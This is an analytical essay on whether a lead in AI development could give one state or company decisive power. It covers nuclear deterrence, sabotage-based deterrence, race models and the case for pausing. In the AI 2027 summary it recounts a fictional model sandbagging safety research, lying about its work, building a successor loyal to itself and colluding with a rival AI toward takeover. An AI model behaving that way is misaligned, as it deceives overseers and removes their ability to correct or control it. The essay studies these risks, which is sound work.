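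*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could undo deterrence. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If the leader could automate most of the thinking involved in designing and producing weapons, it could afford thousands of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the taboo against it. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

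The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of stopping it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender goes broke first. Making interceptors ten times cheaper would only make the two costs equal. To reverse the ratio, Pimpale imagines interceptors that are a hundred times cheaper, at $100,000 each.

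Pimpale's own figures also make the tenfold saving look optimistic. At two space launch companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and production. That is possible, since some satellite parts sell for far more than their materials cost, but it would probably take years.

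A rival three months behind would get the same savings three months later. Pimpale's scenario would work only if the rival stayed well behind until the leader had built the satellites and interceptors. That could happen to a rival with far fewer chips, but not to one with equal resources.

Faster routes would rely on things that already exist. The United States probably collects far more satellite and signals data than its analysts can read, and better AI could search it without any new satellites. AI could also find weaknesses in command networks, or help the leader divide its opponents politically. Winter-Levy grants that new forms of power may emerge that bypass nuclear weapons, but adds that states have a poor record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda.

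That record comes from states with human-level abilities, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence. AI could invent something nobody has thought of, and the obstacles we know of today don't rule that out. Still, the invention would have to work the first time, against an enemy that may retaliate, and the leader's government would have to trust it. Overpowering a nuclear state therefore probably requires a much larger gap than winning most other contests.

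### Acting before the gap opens

Rivals could join forces, since they would often fear the leader more than each other. Christiano expected countries at war to share technology with their allies until only a handful of factions remained, and AI developers could do something similar. In the six-month version of the example, a single follower has to go twice as fast as the leader did to catch up. If AI did all the research, and three followers each had as many chips as the leader, together they might go up to three times as fast. They would lose some of this gain because some experiments can't start until others finish. The competing companies would also need to agree on the merger very quickly.

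Rivals could also slow the leader down. An attack that sets the leader back three months would erase a three-month lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Their argument begins with what a rival stands to lose. If another country builds superintelligence and controls it, the rival may find itself at that country's mercy. If the country builds it and loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the rival has a reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it has the means. They describe a ladder of increasingly aggressive actions:

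1. Spy on the developer's staff, messages and facilities.
2. Secretly damage training runs, for example by altering data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centers or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centers or the power plants that serve them.
5. Threaten other targets, or widen the conflict.

If every government knows that its rivals will do this, none should start an all-out attempt at domination. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation. They argue that a country couldn't escape it by moving its data centers underground, because building there would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and wouldn't stop hackers or insiders.

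They think governments need to maintain the arrangement by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, putting large data centers far from cities, and keeping chips away from reckless regimes. Inspections could show that a data center was only serving customers, and AI inspectors might be able to check this without revealing trade secrets.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

A rival has to know when to act, which may be the hardest part. Nuclear tests are difficult to hide, but AI companies keep their best models private and may not know when progress will speed up sharply. Some progress also comes from better algorithms, which don't depend on one gigantic training run that a rival could watch for. The danger might come from thousands of AI researchers running experiments that look ordinary.

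Sabotage may also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even well-equipped states have rarely managed very damaging cyberattacks in wartime. A leading project could use its AI to fix its own security flaws and watch its staff more closely. If secret sabotage and cyberattacks both failed, rivals would have only missiles left, and a government might fire them at a data center because of a mistaken report about what was inside.

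Bombing a nuclear-armed country is much riskier than secretly damaging its computers. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but neither Iraq nor China had nuclear weapons then. The leader's nuclear weapons deter attacks on its data centers, just as the follower's deter attacks by the leader. Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear states tend to go to whichever side cares more and will run the greater risk. A follower that expects to lose its independence might care more than the leader does about a few data centers, so its threat would not be empty, but it would still be gambling that the leader also believed the follower cared more.

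Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence works only if the leader's government expects an attack on its AI projects, and it has no reason to expect one if it thinks superintelligence is far off or won't change the balance of power. Sabotaging large data centers also would not stop people from discovering better algorithms or making better chips. Developers might eventually be able to make progress without a large data center, so deterrence could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it forever.

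They don't reject MAIM altogether, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. Even a temporary delay could be worthwhile if a catastrophe or one country's domination seemed close. MAIM seems to protect rivals from a leader best early on, when spying and quiet sabotage still work and nobody has to consider missiles.

### How much warning rivals would have

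Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, the leader will be much stronger for a time. Something like this happened in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realized, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

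A steady five-year transition gives rivals time to notice and respond. They can build more missiles and submarines, form alliances, negotiate limits or invest in their own AI. Pimpale warns that the leader has little reason to sign a treaty if only the follower benefits. But with equal resources, the follower would never be more than half a progress-year behind and would have real bargaining power.

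In the six-month version, the gap grows from half a progress-year to five progress-years in the first three months. A government that took those three months to understand what was happening would have three left before its rival had superintelligence. That would be enough time to send its submarines to sea, spread out its mobile launchers and put its forces on higher alert, but not to build a new fleet, and probably not to negotiate and verify a treaty. Sabotage would be possible only if its spies and hackers had gained access beforehand.

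Governments that expect such a short transition may decide they have to act before it begins, based only on forecasts. Some might then attack a project that was never going to succeed. They might also give officers more authority to launch nuclear weapons quickly, which would make an accidental war more likely even if nobody ever gained the power to disarm them.

How much warning rivals get depends on what they can see as well as how long the transition lasts. They would see thousands of new satellites or a chain of missile defense sites during construction, but they might not notice that an AI system had suddenly become much better at searching old satellite data. A five-year transition could also give them little warning if it was slow until the last six months, because nothing before then would have looked alarming.

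The leader also needs time to use its gap. In a short transition, it gets a large gap but has only months to use it, so it would have to rely on software, existing weapons and threats. In a long, steady transition, it has years to build new weapons, but so does a follower with nearly equal AI. Rivals would be in most danger if a quick jump in software were followed by a long period in which they couldn't get enough chips to catch up, because the leader would then have both a large gap and time to build new weapons.

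## Who would hold the power, and whether being first is worth racing for

Even if the leading developer could overpower every rival, its managers could decide how to use that power only if their AI obeyed them and their government let them. Otherwise, the power could go to a few people inside the company, the government, a group of allied governments, or the AI itself.

### The company and its government

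Christiano doubted that a company could outfight the world, but *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less time if progress accelerated. A major power has an army and can send police into a data center, while a company with brilliant AI has no army or police, and at least one government could arrest its staff and seize its chips.

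Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence so far of how a conflict between an AI company and the government might go. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation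 under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

So the government can hurt a leading developer, though judges disagree about how far it may go. The government did not get control of Claude, and Anthropic released its best model yet in November. But if a developer's influence over its models counts as a security risk, a government that depended on superintelligence would have a strong reason to want that influence itself.

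The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a milder form of control. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence.") Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and each company stays in charge of its own models.

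The process takes four months from the signing to the standards. If a government started a similar process on the day the leader reached human level, a six-month transition would be two-thirds over before there were any standards. The courts are no faster, since the Pentagon case was still open in mid-November, three months after the California ruling. In a five-year transition, a government would have time to try voluntary commitments, find them too weak and pass a law.

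Governments can sometimes act much faster, as the Commerce Department did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two models. But restricting what a company does is easier than running an AI project, which takes people who understand the models, and most of those people work for the company. A short transition therefore favors whoever is already running the project when the transition begins.

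### Small groups and allies

Kokotajlo replied to Christiano that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, both strengthened by technology, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than by fighting it. He usually also imagined that AIs had already taken over the company.

This is a good reply, because in practice an army belongs to whoever controls the state. But the company would have to win over or deceive many people, which normally takes years. Superhuman advisers might do it faster if every senior official came to rely on them. The company would also have to keep other parts of the government from noticing, which is probably easier for six months than for five years.

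A few people could take control of the company in a similar way. In AI 2027, some executives and officials running the leading project fantasize about taking over the world. They could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them while it appeared to obey everyone, then wait until the government and the economy depended on it. Each could argue that somebody worse would otherwise do it first. An executive might fear that the president will claim the AI's loyalty, and the president might object that nobody elected the executive.

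Nobody in the story tries to give the AI a hidden loyalty. Some are too decent, and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. The project's AI also reasons in plain English at this stage, so researchers looking for signs of disobedience would find a hidden loyalty too. The project's committee then requires all its members to approve any change to the AI's rules and lets each of them read the logs of everyone's conversations with the best models.

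Past rulers needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, that robotic police and soldiers could free a dictator from the threat of coups and rebellions, perhaps permanently. He had China in mind, but the argument applies just as well to an American president or the head of a company.

Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies, led by the United States, to hold the power. That would divide the power among more people, but the allies would need a share in the project before it succeeded, because afterwards the leader would have little reason to give them one. In AI 2027, America's allies are outraged to learn that they have been shown only glimpses of obsolete models. Allies do have some leverage, such as their supply of the machines that chip factories need. Withholding those machines would hardly matter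 in a six-month transition, because the leader would already have most of the chips it was going to use, but in a five-year transition it might get the allies a real say.

### If the AI does not obey

In AI 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival. By September 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. An older model, Agent-3, then finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when they run with random noise added, as if Agent-4 had been doing badly on purpose. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to.

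The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. The safety team wants to stop using it until they know more, while others argue that a pause would give China the lead. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide, and AI 2027 has a separate ending for each decision.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government, and by the end of 2027 humans have probably lost their last chance to control what happens. Agent-5 later makes a deal with China's AI, which is also disloyal, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030. The United States leads the race until the end, but neither its government nor OpenBrain ever controls the superintelligence.

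In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying about its work and shuts it down. Its replacement is easier to understand but speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its entire lead. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to close the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, against 10% for its Chinese rival, and it slowly regains the lead. By April 2028 it has an obedient superintelligence, controlled by a committee of between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the president.

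The happier "slowdown" ending of AI 2027 depends on two pieces of luck. OpenBrain can give up its whole lead because it can then get five times as many chips as its rival, and its researchers need only a few months to work out how to make the AI trustworthy. A leader without spare chips, or with a harder technical problem, would have faced a much worse choice. AI 2027 says that this ending is not a recommendation.

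In November 2026, Christiano warned an audience in Toronto of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

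In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano spoke for himself rather than for OpenAI, whose board he had just joined. He saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control it, and he hoped AIs would find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

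If he is even roughly right, loss of control greatly reduces what a lead is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage unless someone stays in control of the AI. An intelligence explosion would widen the capability gap, but it would also leave less time to check whether each new model can be trusted. A three-month lead would therefore be most powerful in a short transition, which is also when the AI is most likely to end up with the power.

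### Putting a value on being first

These considerations can be combined into a rough formula:

value of being first = chance that the lead gives decisive advantage × chance that the leader keeps control of its AI × value of winning − added risk from haste

The last term is the extra chance of catastrophe that comes from hurrying, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. This term leaves out danger that would exist no matter who went first. If a rival would soon build an equally dangerous AI, the leader can't avoid that danger by coming second.

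The table applies the formula to the example, with illustrative numbers and the assumption that the follower has as many chips as the leader.

| | Six-month transition | Five-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a three-month lead gives decisive advantage | 30% | 2% |
| Chance that the leader keeps control | 50% | 80% |
| Value of winning | 100 | 100 |
| Expected gain | 15 | 1.6 |
| Extra chance of catastrophe from haste | 10 points | 3 points |
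| Cost of catastrophe | 100 | 100 |
| Value of being first | +5 | −1.4 |

The 30% reflects a capability gap of about three progress-years, which might be enough to overpower rivals. The 2% reflects a lead that has nearly disappeared by the end. The 50% follows Christiano's remark about even odds, and the 80% assumes that developers use the extra years to find and fix mistakes. The figures for haste are guesses.

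In the five-year case, hurrying isn't worth the risk because there is so little to gain. In the six-month case, the expected gain and expected loss are both large and close in size, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If the chance of keeping control is 30% instead of 50%, the value of hurrying falls to −1. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, it falls to −5. But if losing to a rival would mean living under its rule, the value of winning should include avoiding that. Doubling the value of winning to 200 raises the total to +20.

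People on the same side would also disagree about the value of winning. An executive who expects to sit on the committee that controls superintelligence might value winning at 100, while a citizen with no say over that committee might value it much less, or even prefer that nobody win.

### How a lead pays for safety

The added risk from haste is an input to the formula, but developers choose how much to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e is 1, a team considers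 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, so trying to win is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

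The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of hostility. With a lead of 0.3 and full hostility, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If hostility falls by half, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. A larger lead and a friendlier rival both make the leader safer.

The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, before anyone knows which team will be ahead or by how much. The figures assume that the largest possible skill gap between teams equals the advantage from giving up all safety.

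| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest here when teams don't know where they stand, because they have no particular reason to gamble. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close, take bigger risks. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing exact measurements of a lead, although rivals also need some information about each other to make agreements.

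The percentages depend on how much skill matters. If the range of skill is twice as wide, the risk for two hostile teams that know everything falls from 67% to 42%. The model is also very simple. Each team chooses once, and nobody can pause, negotiate or inspect a rival.

### Whether rivals could hold back together

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether two countries should race. They start with payoffs that favor racing, then change them one at a time. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes for one country.

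| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At step 1, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

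Step 2 makes a mutual race worse. Besides AI takeover, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do as they're told. Making AI obedient, by itself, solves only the problem of AI takeover. But both countries still race, because a payoff of 1 is better than a payoff of 0.

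Step 3 reduces what a country gains by racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate. If the other country holds back, racing is then no better than holding back too. But racing is never worse, so a nervous government would probably still race.

The argument against racing therefore depends on step 4. If holding back together is worth 5, each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, holding back is better if the other country is more than one-third likely to hold back too. The exact fraction means little, because the numbers only rank outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think inspections and penalties for cheating could make cooperation worthwhile and likely enough.

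The length of the transition affects which step is most realistic. In a five-year transition between equals, a country that raced alone would gain little, so step 4 is believable. In a six-month transition, racing alone might bring a decisive advantage, and a government that valued that advantage at more than 5 would face the prisoner's dilemma again.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not stop a race

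Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies roughly that situation. Two sides are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy its AI before the other does. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

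V is the value of the AI if it works, π is the chance that it is safe, D is what a catastrophe would cost each side, and I is the cost of building the AI. A side deploys when leading is better than following. Since (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, it cancels out, and the condition is just

V > I ÷ π

A side that waits suffers the same catastrophe if its rival's AI goes wrong, so the fear of catastrophe is no reason to wait.

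The table assumes that building the AI costs 1 and that the AI has a 90% chance of being safe. It shows how valuable the AI must be before a side deploys it, and how valuable it must be before deploying it is worthwhile.

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Deploys to beat a rival | Worthwhile for the leader | Worthwhile for both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 12 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112 | 223 |

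Between the first two thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", a side deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. Making the catastrophe ten times worse widens the region but doesn't delay deployment. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't attack can expect to stay at peace. The harm from a nuclear war then counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

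The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI at the same moment. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance the rival will wait if the other side does, and that nothing is lost if both wait. A tenth of the catastrophe term then stays in the calculation. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1,000, the threshold for deploying rises from 1.1 to about 12. So even a modest chance that the rival would wait makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025 by modeling the decision before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

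The cancellation also fails if one side thinks its own AI is safer. That side then has more reason to race the worse a catastrophe would be. If a developer thinks its AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 80%, it will expect going first to reduce the risk by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the cost of building the AI, that reduction is worth ten times the building cost. The people who fear AI most may therefore race hardest, provided they also trust themselves most. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who can't all be right about being the safest.

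Tan suggests two remedies. A regulator could require developers to pay a deposit that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. To match the full social cost, the deposit would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each side, which nobody could afford if the catastrophe were global ruin. Smaller deposits would help somewhat. Alternatively, the winner could promise the loser a share of the gains. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, a share of about 48% would remove the incentive to deploy too early.

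A promise to share is hard to believe in a race for decisive advantage, because a winner with that much power could break it. Sharing is more credible if the transition is long and the follower stays strong enough to insist on it. If the transition is short, the two sides would have to build the promise into the AI or its chips beforehand. AI 2027 describes a similar arrangement, in which both countries switch to chips that run only an AI designed to enforce their treaty.

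### Whether to use a lead or spend it

The case for racing is strongest if someone will gain a decisive advantage anyway. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let its owner defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, and that a lead of only months could be enough if progress were fast. If China had that power, he argues, it could impose its will abroad and make its rule at home permanent. He calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

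He also wants a lead for the sake of safety. A leader could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its AI can be trusted. He thinks having a lead of two years instead of two months could easily decide whether this is possible, and that two months would leave no margin.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that developers need room to slow down. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Developing AI twice as fast also halves the time researchers have to study each generation before the next. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing creates this room, because a rival may speed up in response. Both countries would then have less time, without either gaining a longer lead.

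I think the main weakness in Aschenbrenner's argument is that racing improves safety only if it lengthens the lead by more than it shortens the time available. Anthropic's public lead over Moonshot in 2026 was about two to seven months. The six-month delay he suggests would use up nearly all of that lead or exceed it, and is twice the three-month lead in the example.

If the leader in the example takes a smaller pause, stopping for two months just after reaching human level, its lead shrinks to one month. In the six-month transition, that cuts the gap from 5 progress-years to 1.7, before allowing for copying. The leader may give up its chance to dominate, but it gets two months of work from AI researchers who could concentrate on safety. In the five-year transition, the gap falls from half a progress-year to less than a fifth of one. Neither gap would have let the leader dominate an equally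 equipped follower, so the leader loses very little by pausing.

Leading companies have already accepted short delays. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A pause of that length would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic gave up more time by postponing its next model for six weeks. These decisions suggest that companies can pause despite competition, but they don't show that one would stop for several months while a rival caught up.

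Christiano wants a broader pause. He told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The American companies would then lose the lead that gave them time to work on safety, and they would have to keep racing even if their own models were becoming dangerous.

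Nobody yet knows whether the transition will take six months or five years. RAND has proposed a strategy called "Freedom of Action" for a government facing this uncertainty. Mowshowitz makes the useful point that any such plan must neither assume there is time beyond 2027 nor fail if superintelligence takes longer.

An all-out race fails this test because in a long transition it sacrifices safety for a lead that will probably fade. A plan to negotiate a treaty once human-level AI exists also fails, because a short transition would leave no time for it. Guarding model weights well makes sense in either case. So does deciding in advance who can order a halt and who must approve changes to what the AI obeys. A government can also train its own experts and work out with rivals how each would check the other's data centers. Little will be lost by making these preparations if the transition turns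 out to be long, and there won't be time to start them once a short one begins.
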